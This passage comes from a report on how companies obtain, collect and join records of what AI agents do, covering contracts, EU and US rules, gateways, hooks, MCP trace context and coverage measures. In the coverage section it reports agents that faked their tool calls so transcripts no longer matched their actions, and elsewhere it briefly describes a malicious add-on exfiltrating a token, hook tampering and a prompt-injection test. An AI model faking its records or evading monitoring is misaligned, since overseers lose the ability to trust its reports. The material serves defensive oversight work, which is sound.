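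Keeping more records also gives attackers more to steal, and Bengio and colleagues cite Google's warning that logs become targets. The vendor can remove passwords and access keys before sending the records. It can also replace each other sensitive value, such as a bank account number, with the same code every time it appears, so that an investigator can follow one account through a trace without learning its number. Delivering the records to the customer's storage also helps if the vendor then keeps its own copy for less time.

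Full traces also affect employees, because they show what each person asked for and when. The ordinary records can use a code instead of the employee's name. Someone outside the monitoring team can hold the list that matches codes to names, and look up a name only for a reason agreed in advance. This makes casual surveillance harder, but the records still aren't anonymous, because the wording of a request often reveals who wrote it. That is another reason to keep prompts for less time than metadata.

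### What gives a customer bargaining power

A customer has the most leverage before it signs a contract and the next most before it renews. After signing, a vendor has little commercial reason to build an export for one customer. Contracts that renew automatically often require notice months ahead, and the customer needs time before that date to try an alternative, because a threat to leave is not very convincing without one. The customer may also have leverage mid-contract, when the vendor wants it to accept new terms for an added agent function. The accounting company could be in that position if it built its agent into a package that the customer had already bought.

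A buyer's size helps less than one might expect. GSA negotiates for one of the largest buyers in the world, and it still had to give up some of the data rights it first proposed. Its March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, counted logs and metadata as government data. The law firm Alston & Bird reports that industry representatives at a public session in July asked GSA to exclude both from the outputs that the government would own. According to Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the final definition of outputs excludes "technical system-level generated information". It is unclear how much of an agent's trace that phrase covers.

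GSA still kept a right to see a summary of an agent's steps. This suggests that customers should ask for access to records and a licence to use them, without negotiating over who owns them. An investigator only needs to read the records, but ownership matters to a vendor that wants to use the data to improve its product.

Small customers can negotiate jointly. GSA's OneGov programme negotiates with suppliers on behalf of the whole government, and *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026) reports that one such agreement gives government customers discounts on licences and pilots until September 2028. This example concerns price, but a group of hospitals or universities could also attach a standard records annex to a joint purchase. They would probably have to agree on one annex first, because a vendor can easily refuse twenty different lists of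 fields.

A small company that buys alone can ask whether the vendor sells to the US government. A vendor that does may already have built an interface for agent records, and offering it to another customer costs much less than building one. The company can also compare what rival vendors publish about their records and choose accordingly. If none of this works, it can still deny the agent the permission that makes the missing records necessary.

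### How Microsoft came to give away security logs

Microsoft's cloud logs are the best-known case of a vendor giving customers records it had previously sold at a premium. In June 2023, a US federal agency noticed unusual activity in its Microsoft 365 audit logs. A group linked to China, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had been reading email at about 25 organisations for a month, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins broadening free cloud logging capabilities*. The victims included the State and Commerce departments and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo.

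The attackers had used a stolen Microsoft key to forge the tokens that let a user into an account. TechTarget's *Microsoft to expand free cloud logging following recent hacks* reports, citing an advisory by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), that the affected agency detected them only because it had enabled enhanced logging. CISA and the FBI knew of no other log that would have revealed the intrusion. Only customers with a premium licence could get the necessary records, so an organisation on a cheaper plan could have had the same intruder in its mailboxes without being able to find out.

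CISA officials told reporters that they would press Microsoft and other companies to provide security without additional fees. About a week later, Microsoft announced that it would provide security logs at no extra charge. Customers with cheaper licences would get more than 30 additional types of log data, and default retention would double from 90 to 180 days (Axios, *Microsoft will expand access to security logs after China-based hack*, 2023). Senator Ron Wyden welcomed the change but said the company had an incentive to deliver insecure products and then sell security as an extra, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

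The expanded logging was due to start in September 2023, according to The Record's *CISA works with Microsoft to expand cloud logging*, but Microsoft did not extend the logs to every federal agency, regardless of licence, until February 2024. It then switched them on automatically, according to a CISA statement reported by The Hacker News (2024). Customers who are promised additional logs should get a delivery date in writing.

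The case is encouraging for small customers because pressure from one very large buyer changed the standard product for commercial customers too. But these logs already existed, and Microsoft only had to change who could see them. An agent vendor that has never recorded its tool calls would have to build the logging first. Microsoft also made the change only after a breach of a cabinet member's email, and customers can't rely on a similar event to move their own vendors.

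### Which laws oblige a vendor to hand over records

Laws on record-keeping are easy to mistake for laws on access. The table separates the two duties.

| Rule | Who it binds | Duty to create or keep records | Duty to give records to the customer | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Provider of a high-risk system | Build in automatic logging | None | 2 December 2027 for most listed uses |
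| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Provider of a high-risk system | None | Instructions only, which explain how to collect and read logs where relevant | Same |
| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Provider of a high-risk system | Keep logs under its control for at least six months | None | Same |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(6) | Customer that uses a high-risk system | Keep logs under its control for at least six months | None | Same |
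| DORA, Article 30 | EU financial firm; the vendor through its contract | None specific to agents | Access and audit rights for critical or important functions; return of data at the end | 17 January 2025 |
| EU Data Act, switching rules | Cloud vendor | None | Exportable data, when the customer moves elsewhere | 12 September 2025 |
| GSA's AI clause | Contractor that sells AI through GSA contracts | None identified for agent traces | Summary of the agent's recorded steps | 19 October 2026 |

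### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as choosing job applicants, assessing creditworthiness, marking students and running critical infrastructure. The invoice agent would normally fall outside this list, but an agent that ranks job applicants would be on it, even if it came from the same vendor and used the same model.

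Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be designed to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and let the customer monitor the system's operation. Article 13 requires the provider, usually the vendor, to supply instructions for use. Where relevant, these describe the mechanisms that let the customer collect, store and interpret the logs.

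Article 19 requires the provider, and Article 26(6) the customer, to keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Each party must keep logs only to the extent that they are under its control. If the recruitment agent runs on the vendor's servers and the vendor exports nothing, the vendor has to keep the logs and the customer has nothing to keep. Neither article requires the vendor to send the customer a copy. A regulator can demand the provider's logs under Article 21, but a customer has no such right.

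A customer can still use these articles to argue for access to records. Article 26(5) obliges it to monitor the system, and Article 12 obliges the provider to design the logs with that monitoring in mind. A vendor that tells its customer to monitor a recruitment agent but refuses every record will have to justify the refusal. The argument is useful in a negotiation but untested, because the duties don't yet apply, and the words "where relevant" in Article 13 leave a vendor some room to object.

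A customer that successfully negotiates for logs can also take on new duties. Once the logs are in its storage, they are under its control, and if the system is high-risk, Article 26(6) requires the customer to keep them for at least six months. Six months is 181 to 184 days, so the 180-day default retention in Microsoft's and GitHub's audit logs would fall slightly short. The sample clause therefore uses seven months.

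The AI Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. For the uses listed in Annex III, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly. A customer that buys a recruitment agent in early 2027 should therefore write the logging duties into its contract rather than wait for the Act to impose them.

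The EU's Data Act could help a customer that is leaving a vendor. It gives customers of cloud services, including many kinds of hosted software, a right to move their "exportable data" to another provider or to their own machines. Exportable data includes metadata generated by the customer's use of the service but excludes the vendor's trade secrets. An agent's trace seems to qualify as such metadata, though a vendor might well argue that the trade-secret exclusion applies. Proposals to amend the Data Act were still under negotiation when the AI Omnibus took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

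### EU rules for financial firms

Banks, insurers and investment firms in the EU have a much stronger position. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) regulates how they depend on technology suppliers, and Article 30 lists terms that their contracts must contain. The duty falls on the financial firm, but negotiations over these terms tend to be shorter because the firm would break the law if it accepted a supplier's refusal to include them.

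DORA requires every contract for a technology service to cover the return of the firm's data in an easily accessible format if the contract ends or the supplier fails. The contract must also oblige the supplier to help when an incident affects the service, at no extra cost or at a price set beforehand. This obligation is similar to the sample clause's paragraph on incidents, but DORA does not specify which records the help must include.

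If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also set precise performance targets, require notice of developments that could materially affect the service, and grant a right to monitor the supplier's performance continuously. That right includes unrestricted access, inspection and audit by the firm, someone it appoints and its regulator. If an inspection would affect other clients' rights, the parties may agree on another form of assurance, which vendors with shared servers usually want.

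A right to inspect does not guarantee a feed of records. A bank could satisfy Article 30 with an annual audit and learn what its agent did only months later. But the article's requirement for precise targets gives the bank a good reason to ask for delivery times and completeness figures. A vendor that has agreed to these for one bank has less reason to refuse them to the next.

### US federal purchasing rules

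GSA's clause comes closest to directly requiring contractors to hand over agent records. Under paragraph (f), as Zava describes it, the contractor must supply a summary of the agent's recorded intermediate actions, the choice of model for each task, the sources the agent retrieved and access by human reviewers. The summary must be available through a documented interface and include an audit trail for administrators. The clause expressly does not treat the summary as a faithful explanation of the model's reasoning.

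The duty has large gaps. It covers these functions only to the extent that the system performs and records them, so a vendor that keeps few records has little to provide. If a required capability does not exist at contract award, the contractor may develop it on a best-effort basis and provide an interim substitute. A summary may also omit the tool arguments and retrieved lists that an investigator needs. For the invoice agent, it could show a search followed by fourteen emails without showing how the agent chose the recipients. Zava advises buyers to request one summary during the pilot and check what is missing.

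Other paragraphs of the clause support the duty. The government may run its own automated tests on the system as deployed, and the contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools for them. According to Wiley Rein, contractors must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, and the clause overrides conflicting online terms. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may also suspend use of the model at any time. The June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor dealt with the performance problem.

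The clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and the model receives or produces government data. It does not cover AI that contractors use only internally. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that serves as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. Contracting officers can add it to existing contracts at their discretion, so an agency with an older agreement may have to ask for it.

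Private companies get no rights from the clause, but they can copy it into their own contracts. It requires the contractor to permanently delete government data, including copies and backups, when a contract ends, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. A company that adopted that term unchanged could lose the vendor's copy of the records just as a dispute over the agent's last months began. The company should download and check the records before it confirms the deletion, and order the vendor in writing to preserve anything connected with an open complaint.

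## Collecting and joining records on the customer's side

Negotiations with a vendor can take months and may fail, but a customer can start collecting its own records immediately. To do so, the customer needs the agent's work to pass through at least one system the customer controls. The number of such points depends mostly on where the agent runs.

### Five collection points

A model gateway is a server between the agent and the model provider. The customer replaces the provider's address with the gateway's in the agent's settings. For each call, the gateway checks who is calling, adds the provider's access key, forwards the request and keeps a copy of the request and the reply. The agent should have no other way to reach the model, so only the gateway should hold the key and the firewall should block direct connections. Levine, Lejeail and Mooney report in *What we learned about AI agent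 security by monitoring our agents* that Datadog, a monitoring company, found some of its own agents sending requests directly to providers such as OpenAI.

Agents usually resend the conversation with every model call, so this gateway also captures tool results, such as the fourteen invoices, as they return to the model. It is also the best place to see what the model received. Agent software summarises a conversation that gets too long, and the summary may leave out an instruction. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test in which such summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. If an employee told the agent not to email clients with disputed bills and a summary dropped that instruction, the chat transcript would still contain it, but the recorded model call would show that the model no longer had it.

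A model gateway doesn't record anything that happens before or outside a model call. Levine and colleagues describe a malicious add-on for Claude Code that researchers reproduced in a controlled test. The add-on fetched the developer's GitHub access token and sent it to the attacker while Claude Code was still preparing the prompt. Claude then refused to run the add-on. A gateway would have recorded the refusal, which looks like a success, but not the theft of the token.

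The gateway also becomes a target, since it handles every agent's prompts and often holds the keys. In March 2026, according to Levine and colleagues, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a program that many companies use as a gateway. A customer's register should therefore list the gateway, its version and the agents that depend on it.

An MCP gateway sits between the agent and the servers that provide its tools, and can record the name, arguments and result of each tool call that passes through it. It misses calls to tools built into the agent, such as a command line or file editor. It also misses calls to MCP servers that run as local programs, because the agent doesn't use the network to communicate with them.

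Hooks can fill that gap. A hook that runs before a tool call receives the tool's name and arguments and can often block the call, while one that runs afterward receives the result. Hooks run inside the session, so they can usually record its identifier, which makes the records much easier to match later. But the vendor decides which events trigger a hook, and a hook, like a transcript, may record a script as a single command even if the script deletes 200 files.

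A user, or an agent with access to the settings, may also be able to edit a hook. Customers should install hooks through administrator-imposed settings and send the records off the computer immediately. They should also test what happens when a hook crashes, because an agent that continues after the crash will leave no record of that step.

Monitoring software on the computer runs at a lower level than the agent, so it can record processes, file changes and network connections no matter which program causes them. It could capture the 200 deletions and the connection that sent out the GitHub token. It usually can't show what the user asked for, and when traffic to a model provider is encrypted, it records the connection but not the contents.

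On Linux, eBPF can reveal more by running small, pre-checked programs in the operating system's core. OpenTelemetry (2026) released the first stable version of an eBPF tool in October. It captures traces and metrics from running programs without changes to their source code, so it suits vendor programs that the customer cannot modify. Its basic output is request rates, errors and delays, so it complements security software but doesn't replace it. AgentSight, the research system that divides agents into three parts, uses eBPF to read model traffic before encryption and match it with operating-system events.

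Finally, the systems the agent acts on can keep audit logs. These effect records exist wherever the agent runs, but the customer may have to switch on the useful parts. Amazon's cloud, for example, logs administrative changes by default but not reads of individual stored files, which cost extra to log. Levine and colleagues also found that an application's log may capture an agent's final call without the prompt, document or tool result that led to it.

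| Collection point | Agent built into an application | Agent on the vendor's machines | Vendor's program on the customer's computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gateway | No, unless the vendor offers a setting | No, unless the vendor offers a setting | Yes, if the program accepts a gateway address |
| MCP gateway | Only for tools reached through the customer's gateway | Only for tools reached through the customer's gateway | Yes, except for built-in tools and local servers |
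| Hooks | No | Only if the vendor runs the customer's hooks | Yes, if the program supports them |
| Monitoring software | No | No | Yes |
| Audit logs of systems acted on | For systems outside the application | For the customer's systems | For the customer's systems |

### Why a hosted agent often leaves only the audit log

The customer cannot install anything on the vendor's machines and usually cannot redirect a hosted agent's model calls. The agent first reaches the customer's systems when it asks to read a file or send a message, so the log of the system that receives the request is often the only record the customer can collect. For the invoice agent, this is the mail log.

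However, if the hosted agent reaches company data through an MCP server that the customer runs, the customer can record every call by putting a gateway in front of the server. Some cloud coding agents also run hooks that customers store with their code.

Some hosting services now export traces as well. Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reports that Anthropic began a public beta of OpenTelemetry export in October, including for agents built on its hosted Claude Managed Agents service. The traces go to the developer's monitoring tools, so if the accounting company had built the invoice agent on this service, the company would receive them but its customers would not. The company could hardly claim, though, that producing a trace was technically impossible.

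*The Two-Ledger Model* (Acharya, 2026) is a design for tracking what AI costs per business transaction. Where no gateway is possible, it proposes falling back on other software and the provider's usage figures, and marking each of those records as less reliable. A security team can do the same, so that an investigator can tell which entries the company captured itself and which it copied from a vendor's report.

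### An identity for each agent

If the audit log is the only record, it has to identify the agent. Many logs don't, because the agent works through an employee's credentials or a shared account. Levine and colleagues point out that a log may show that an engineer's token was used to read customer data, but not whether the engineer or an agent made the request. They recommend recording the person or service that started the work, the agent that requested the action, and the account that the receiving system authenticated.

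A company can start by creating a separate account for each agent in its register. The invoice agent, FIN-014, would get an account that can read client contacts and send email from the billing mailbox but cannot open the payroll folder. Its credentials should expire within minutes or hours and, if the receiving system allows it, work only from the vendor's known network addresses.

A separate account identifies the agent but not the employee behind a request. Token exchange, an internet standard, can preserve both identities. The agent presents the employee's token with its own and receives a new token, with narrower permissions, which states that the agent is acting for the employee. The receiving system must also log both names, and the customer should send a test request to check that it does.

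The way a vendor connects its agents often makes it hard to tell which agent took an action. An OAuth grant usually identifies the vendor's application, so if the accounting package uses one connection for all three of its agents, the mail log will contain the same name for each. The customer can ask for one connection per agent. If the vendor refuses, the register should note that the mail log doesn't distinguish the agents.

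MCP is only partly ready for this. According to Model Context Protocol's August 2026 roadmap, its authorisation system assumes that a person approves access in a browser, but many callers are now cloud programs acting for an absent user. Existing servers also rely on pasted keys and long-lived tokens, according to the November roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The maintainers are working on agent identity and delegation, and plan the next release for 30 March 2027. The July release already supports central control of access through a company's identity system. Duraphe, in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, calls this a real improvement because IT teams can grant and revoke an agent's access much as they do for a user.

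### What MCP provides for tracing

Duraphe also faults MCP for lacking built-in standards for tracing and logging. The criticism is fair for logging but too harsh for tracing, because the July specification reserves a place in each message for trace context (Model Context Protocol, *Overview*, 2026). Trace context is a short string containing the identifier of the trace, the identifier of the step that made the call, and a flag showing whether the caller is recording the trace. If every program passes the string on, one trace can follow a tool call from the agent to the MCP server and on to whatever the server calls, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) preview of the release.

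Standardizing the field names was a small but necessary change. Some software already sent trace context this way, but according to the Model Context Protocol proposal behind the change, traces and log matching would break if another developer added a prefix to the field name.

The specification sets the format for the trace context string "when present", but does not require anyone to send it. If a vendor's agent omits it, the customer's gateway can create its own trace identifier. That identifier links the gateway's record to the server's, but not to the vendor's trace or the employee's request.

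Other identifiers in MCP are poor substitutes. The July release removed the session identifier, so each request now stands alone, and any monitoring screen that groups calls by session will stop working for agents that upgrade. Requests still have an identifier, but it only has to differ from those of the sender's other unanswered requests, so the sender can reuse it once that request is answered. The protocol doesn't require or verify the agent software's name and version, so they are useful for sorting records but don't prove who made a call.

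The release did make gateways easier to run. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), network requests must now carry the method and the tool's name in their headers, so a gateway can count and route them without opening the message. Servers reject a request if its headers don't match the message. The arguments are still in the message, so a customer that logs only headers would know that the agent called a mail tool but not whom it wrote to.

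The new version also changes how servers ask for confirmation. If a server needs a user's consent before it deletes files, it replies to the call with a question, and the agent software repeats the call with the answer attached. A gateway that records full messages can capture the answer alongside the action it allowed, but a program that only counts calls would count one deletion as two. Because the agent software sends the answer, the record doesn't prove that a person gave it.

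Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers are phasing out the protocol's built-in logging feature and direct developers to OpenTelemetry instead. The feature will keep working for at least a year. The protocol's March 2026 roadmap listed audit trails among the problems that businesses ran into, to be solved mostly in optional extensions, but the August and November roadmaps do not list them among the priorities. Customers that need an audit trail of MCP calls should build it at their own gateway rather than wait for the protocol to provide one.

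### Converting records to one vocabulary

The customer has records from gateways, hooks, vendors and cloud systems, and each source has its own field names. To search the records together, the customer has to convert them to one vocabulary, and OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are the sensible basis. They define names for operations such as invoking an agent or executing a tool. They also define fields for the agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the model requested, the model that answered, the tokens used and the type of any error.

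*OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the conventions were still unfinished, with no official release, as of 21 August 2026. Wang, who writes for a gateway vendor, also warns that two teams can both send valid OpenTelemetry data but mean different things by a "model call".

The conventions were designed mainly to describe how software runs, so the fields for creating and invoking an agent do not include the credential it used, the human user or an approval. A security team needs all three and has to add its own fields for them, and it should also add the time of arrival. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing agent logs through a monitor and found that the logs rarely contained approvals and never contained timestamps.

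A changed field name can do more damage than a missing one. Version 1.37 of the conventions replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name", according to a history of the changes by the database company Greptime (2026). Suppose a customer has a rule that raises an alert if "gen_ai.system" contains a provider that isn't on the customer's approved list, and an agent update replaces that field with the new one. In many query languages, a comparison with an absent field is neither true nor false, so the rule skips the record. It produces no errors or alerts, just as it would if every agent were using an approved provider.

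Records can arrive with both old and new names for the same field for years, because OpenTelemetry tells developers of older software not to change the names their software sends by default. The customer's collector should copy the value under either name into a single internal field, keep the original record, and raise an alert if the internal field is empty. After each update to an agent or to this conversion, the customer should also test every important rule with a record that should trigger it.

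The rule for detecting unapproved providers should also check the server's address. OpenTelemetry warns that the provider field may differ from the actual provider, since many services accept requests in OpenAI's format.

Tools can take over some of this work. In May 2026, OpenTelemetry's collector gained a function for converting AI telemetry, according to Datadog (2026). Another tool, Weaver, checks whether telemetry follows the conventions. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) acknowledges that adapting a new agent framework still takes substantial engineering time, and describes a trial in which AI agents do much of the work and engineers review it.

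### Joining three sets of records by hand

Suppose the accounting vendor has agreed to supply tool-call records, and the invoice agent saves a copy of each invoice in the company's cloud storage. An investigator wants to know what it did there just after 10:02 and has these entries:

| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:01:50 | Identity log | Issued credential K7 to FIN-014 on behalf of Silva; valid for 15 minutes |
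| 10:02:07 | Vendor | Run 58, user Silva: read clients.csv; succeeded |
| 10:02:09 | Cloud log | K7 read clients.csv; succeeded |
| 10:02:31 | Vendor | Run 58, user Silva: save invoice-1007.pdf; timed out |
| 10:02:33 | Cloud log | K7 saved invoice-1007.pdf; succeeded |
| 10:02:41 | Vendor | Run 58, user Silva: save invoice-1007.pdf; succeeded |
| 10:02:43 | Cloud log | K7 saved invoice-1007.pdf; succeeded |
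| 10:03:20 | Cloud log | K7 read payroll-march.csv; succeeded |

The investigator begins with the credential, because it gives an exact match. The cloud log contains K7, and the identity log shows that K7 belonged to FIN-014, acting for Silva. The vendor's records have no credential field, so the investigator matches them to the cloud log by file and time. In earlier pairs of records that could match in only one way, the cloud log's times were about two seconds later than the vendor's. The investigator therefore searches the six seconds after the vendor's time, which allows for some variation, and finds only one cloud entry for clients.csv. The vendor's record also names Silva as the user, which supports the match. The investigator can now say that Silva's request led the invoice agent, in run 58, to read the client list.

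For invoice 1007, the vendor's records show one failure and one success, while the cloud log shows two successes. Both can be accurate, because the first save may have worked and the reply been lost. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) separates the dispatch of an action, its effect outside the agent and the saved result for this reason. The investigator should use the cloud log to establish what happened to the file. Here the retry only replaced the file with an identical copy, but a retried email would have reached the client twice. If the agent sends the same operation identifier with each attempt, the receiving system can recognise the repeat, and the investigator has a much better join key than time.

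The payroll entry has no counterpart in the vendor's records. Nothing in the entry links it to run 58, even though that was the only run in progress. The vendor may have lost a record, a tool may have read more than it declared, or somebody may have stolen K7. If the network address in the full cloud entry is outside the vendor's range, that would point strongly to theft, but an address inside the range would leave all three explanations open, since an intruder could be working from the vendor's own machines. In either case the company should revoke K7, ask the vendor what happened at 10:03:20 and find out why FIN-014 could open the payroll folder.

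Matching by time gets worse quickly as an agent gets busier. If other runs read the same file at random, at an average rate of r reads per second, the chance that at least one of their reads falls within a window of w seconds is:

P = 1 − e^(−r × w)

The invoice agent's 1,800 monthly sessions come to about eleven an hour during working time. If each session reads the client list once, a six-second window has about a 2% chance of containing another session's read. At ten reads a minute, the chance is 63%. At that rate, the company could make the match exact by issuing a separate credential for each run. Amazon's cloud has an easier option. A program that takes on a role there can put the run identifier in its session name, which appears in the audit log.

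In Acharya's scheme, a program first tries to link records by a shared trace identifier, then by identifiers in MCP and similar protocols, then by a business key such as an order number, and only then by a probable match. It stores the method and a confidence level with every link. In Acharya's simulation, the scheme still assigned more than 99% of AI costs to a transaction when no trace identifiers survived. The data were synthetic, and the figure includes any costs assigned to the wrong transaction, but the result suggests that a customer should preserve invoice and order numbers in every record it can.

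A correct join can also show less than it seems to. Datadog has an alert for sessions that contain both a suspicious prompt and sensitive tool output. Levine and colleagues treat the alert as a lead because it doesn't prove that data left the company. To prove that, they would need another record, such as a network request to an unauthorised address.

### How customers investigated the Drift theft

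In August 2025, hundreds of companies had to search their logs for entries like the payroll one. Drift, an AI chat agent sold by the company Salesloft, talks to visitors on a customer's website and passes sales leads to the customer's Salesforce database, so it held OAuth tokens to its customers' Salesforce accounts. Attackers got into Salesloft's GitHub account, moved on to Drift's cloud systems and stole the tokens. According to Google's Threat Intelligence Group, the attackers used the tokens from 8 to 18 August to export customers' data, which they searched for passwords and access keys. Google estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations.

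The attackers used Drift's tokens from other machines, so even complete records of Drift's conversations would not have shown the exports. The evidence was in the customers' Salesforce logs, where Google advised them to look for unusual activity by the account Drift used and to examine the queries that account had run.

In September 2025, Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, published a detailed reconstruction of an attack on its Salesforce account. The attacker entered the account on 12 August with Drift's credential and spent several days exploring it. On 17 August, from a different network address, the attacker exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes and then deleted the export job. Cloudflare was still able to work out what had happened from the remaining logs. It found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text and replaced them. Salesloft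 cut Drift's connections to Salesforce on 20 August, but Cloudflare didn't hear about the problem until 23 August, six days after the export.

Okta, which sells identity software, had limited the IP addresses from which its Drift token would work, so the attackers' attempt to use it failed. Whether customers had detailed logs depended partly on whether they had paid for Salesforce's full event monitoring, which is sold as an extra. Customers without the query logs could ask Salesforce's support staff for the attackers' queries, but they then depended on a vendor again while responding to the attack.

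### Data volume and cost

The five collection points together can produce more data than a company wants to pay for. In a survey of 2,050 IT professionals by Cisco's Splunk division, 57% of organisations spent more on monitoring than on the infrastructure they monitored (Dubie, 2026, *AI agents drive up telemetry costs, complicate network observability*). A Splunk executive told Dubie that an agent in production emits four to five times more telemetry. Splunk sells monitoring software, and the second figure is a remark in an interview, so a customer should measure its own agents' telemetry before setting a budget.

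If 500 developers each ran 20 tasks a day, and each task produced 2.7 MB of records, the amount Codex produced in the field test, the total would be 27 GB a day, or about 570 GB in a month of 21 working days. At an assumed $4 per gigabyte for a searchable security system, that would cost nearly $2,300 a month.

Much of this data is repetition. If an agent makes 40 model calls and each adds 5 KB to the conversation, the final conversation is 200 KB. But the gateway records the whole conversation so far on every call (5 KB, then 10 KB, then 15 KB), for a total of 4.1 MB. System prompts repeat too, and according to Levine and colleagues, they made up 69% of all input tokens in traces that Datadog analysed. A customer can remove most of this repetition without losing information by storing each message or system prompt once and putting a pointer to it in the log.

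Sampling (keeping only some of the records) saves more but is risky. It suits routine model calls, timing data and successful reads of harmless material. A customer should keep all identity logs and every record of an approval, a blocked attempt, an error, or an action that changes something or sends something out. If the invoice agent misdirects 20 emails, each in a different run, and the company keeps a random 1% of runs, there is only an 18% chance that it has any of those 20 runs on file.

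Software that decides at the start of a run whether to keep its records can't take into account how the run will end. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, the fields that should be available for this early decision on the span that creates an agent are the operation, the provider, the model and the server's address and port. None of these would identify a run that misdirected an invoice. It is safer to hold the records until the run is over, keep all runs with errors or risky actions, and sample the rest.

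Samples from different collection points also have to overlap. If the vendor and the gateway each independently keep a random 10% of runs, only 1% of runs will have both records. Both should select runs by trace identifier so that they keep the same ones. Customers should check the recording flag in incoming trace context, because OpenTelemetry's standard software follows this flag by default. If a vendor's agent marks a trace as unrecorded, the customer's own MCP server can drop its spans for that call.

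Storing full prompts and tool results separately, with restricted access, protects privacy and saves money. The searchable log holds only a pointer to the text and its hash, a digital fingerprint. If nine-tenths of the 570 GB were content, moving it would cut the monthly bill for searchable data from about $2,300 to about $230. Keeping the moved content in ordinary cloud storage would add roughly $12 for each month of data kept. Even after the company deletes the text, it can use the hash to confirm that an email a client produces is the one the agent sent, but only if the text is identical, including spaces.

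An ordinary hash gives little protection to short or predictable values. Anyone who obtains the log could hash every possible invoice number, or a list of known email addresses, and look for matches. Shah and Kathrotia therefore suggest keyed hashes for identifiers, which can't be calculated without a secret key. The company should store the key separately from the log and use the same key at every collection point. If the gateway and the mail system used different keys, the same client would have a different code in each, and their records could not be joined on it.

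## Measuring coverage and checking that it is real

A company that has gathered records from vendors, gateways and audit logs still has to find out how much is missing. It could truthfully report, for the same month, that it monitors 85% of its agents' actions and a third of its agents. To interpret either figure, a reader needs to know what the company counted, where the total came from and whether anyone tested that the records arrive. A record is "usable" if it meets the level that the agent's permissions require.

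### Seven measures and what they hide

| Measure | Formula | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage by agent | Agents that send usable records ÷ estimated number of agents | How much each agent does, and how dangerous it is |
| Coverage by action | Observed actions by agents that send usable records ÷ all observed actions | Risky agents that act rarely; actions nobody observed |
| Coverage by privileged action | The same, for privileged actions only | Dangerous actions missing from the list of privileged ones |
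| Coverage by risk scenario | Scenarios that staff can detect and reconstruct ÷ scenarios on the company's list | Scenarios nobody thought of; differences between agents |
| Field completeness | Records with every required field ÷ records that arrive | Records that never arrive; fields with false values |
| Delivery rate | Test actions whose records arrive ÷ test actions performed | Losses among actions that nobody tested |
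| Delay | Time of arrival − time of action | Missing records, which have no time of arrival |

Privileged actions here are those that call for reconstruction records, such as payments, deletions and emails to clients.

A company that averages completeness over fields can overstate how many of its records are complete. If each of twelve required fields is present in 98% of records and the gaps are independent, the average is 98%, but only 78% of records have all twelve fields. A complete record can also be false. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face learned to fake their tool calls, so that the transcripts no longer matched what the agents had done. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found such techniques in roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed.

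The best measure of delay is the share of test records that arrive within the time limit. If the limit is 15 minutes and, of 200 test records, 150 arrive in time, 30 arrive late and 20 never arrive, the figure is 75%. An average delay would include only the 180 that arrived, so a vendor could improve its average by losing its slowest records.

Microsoft's *Observability for Generative AI and agentic AI systems* recommends two coverage indicators. The first is the proportion of AI systems that send logs and traces to a monitoring system. This is easy to measure, but it counts systems whose records contain too little detail to be useful. The second is the proportion of abuse and security scenarios, such as prompt injection (hidden instructions in material the agent reads) or data theft, that telemetry covers.

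Scenario coverage is only convincing if somebody acts the scenarios out. For example, an employee could put a harmless hidden instruction in a test invoice, and a colleague who doesn't know which invoice was altered could try to identify it from the agent's records. The company should do this separately for each important agent, because the same scenario may be easy to trace in a coding assistant's records but not show up in the invoice agent's.

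### One company's figures

Suppose a company has found 150 agents and estimates, from the overlap between its searches, that about 30 more exist. Over a month, it gets these results:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that send anything | 105 of 180 | 58% |
| Agents that send usable records | 60 of 180 | 33% |
| Observed actions by those 60 agents | 850,000 of 1,000,000 | 85% |
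| Observed privileged actions by those 60 agents | 4,000 of 10,000 | 40% |
| Test actions by those 60 agents whose records arrive | 180 of 200 | 90% |
| Delivered coverage of actions | 85% × 90% | About 77% |

Action coverage is high because the 60 covered agents are busy. They might include coding assistants that read hundreds of files a day. The other agents performed only 150,000 observed actions, but 6,000 of those (4%) were privileged, compared with less than 0.5% of the covered agents' actions. An action the company can't examine is therefore more than eight times as likely to be privileged as one it can.

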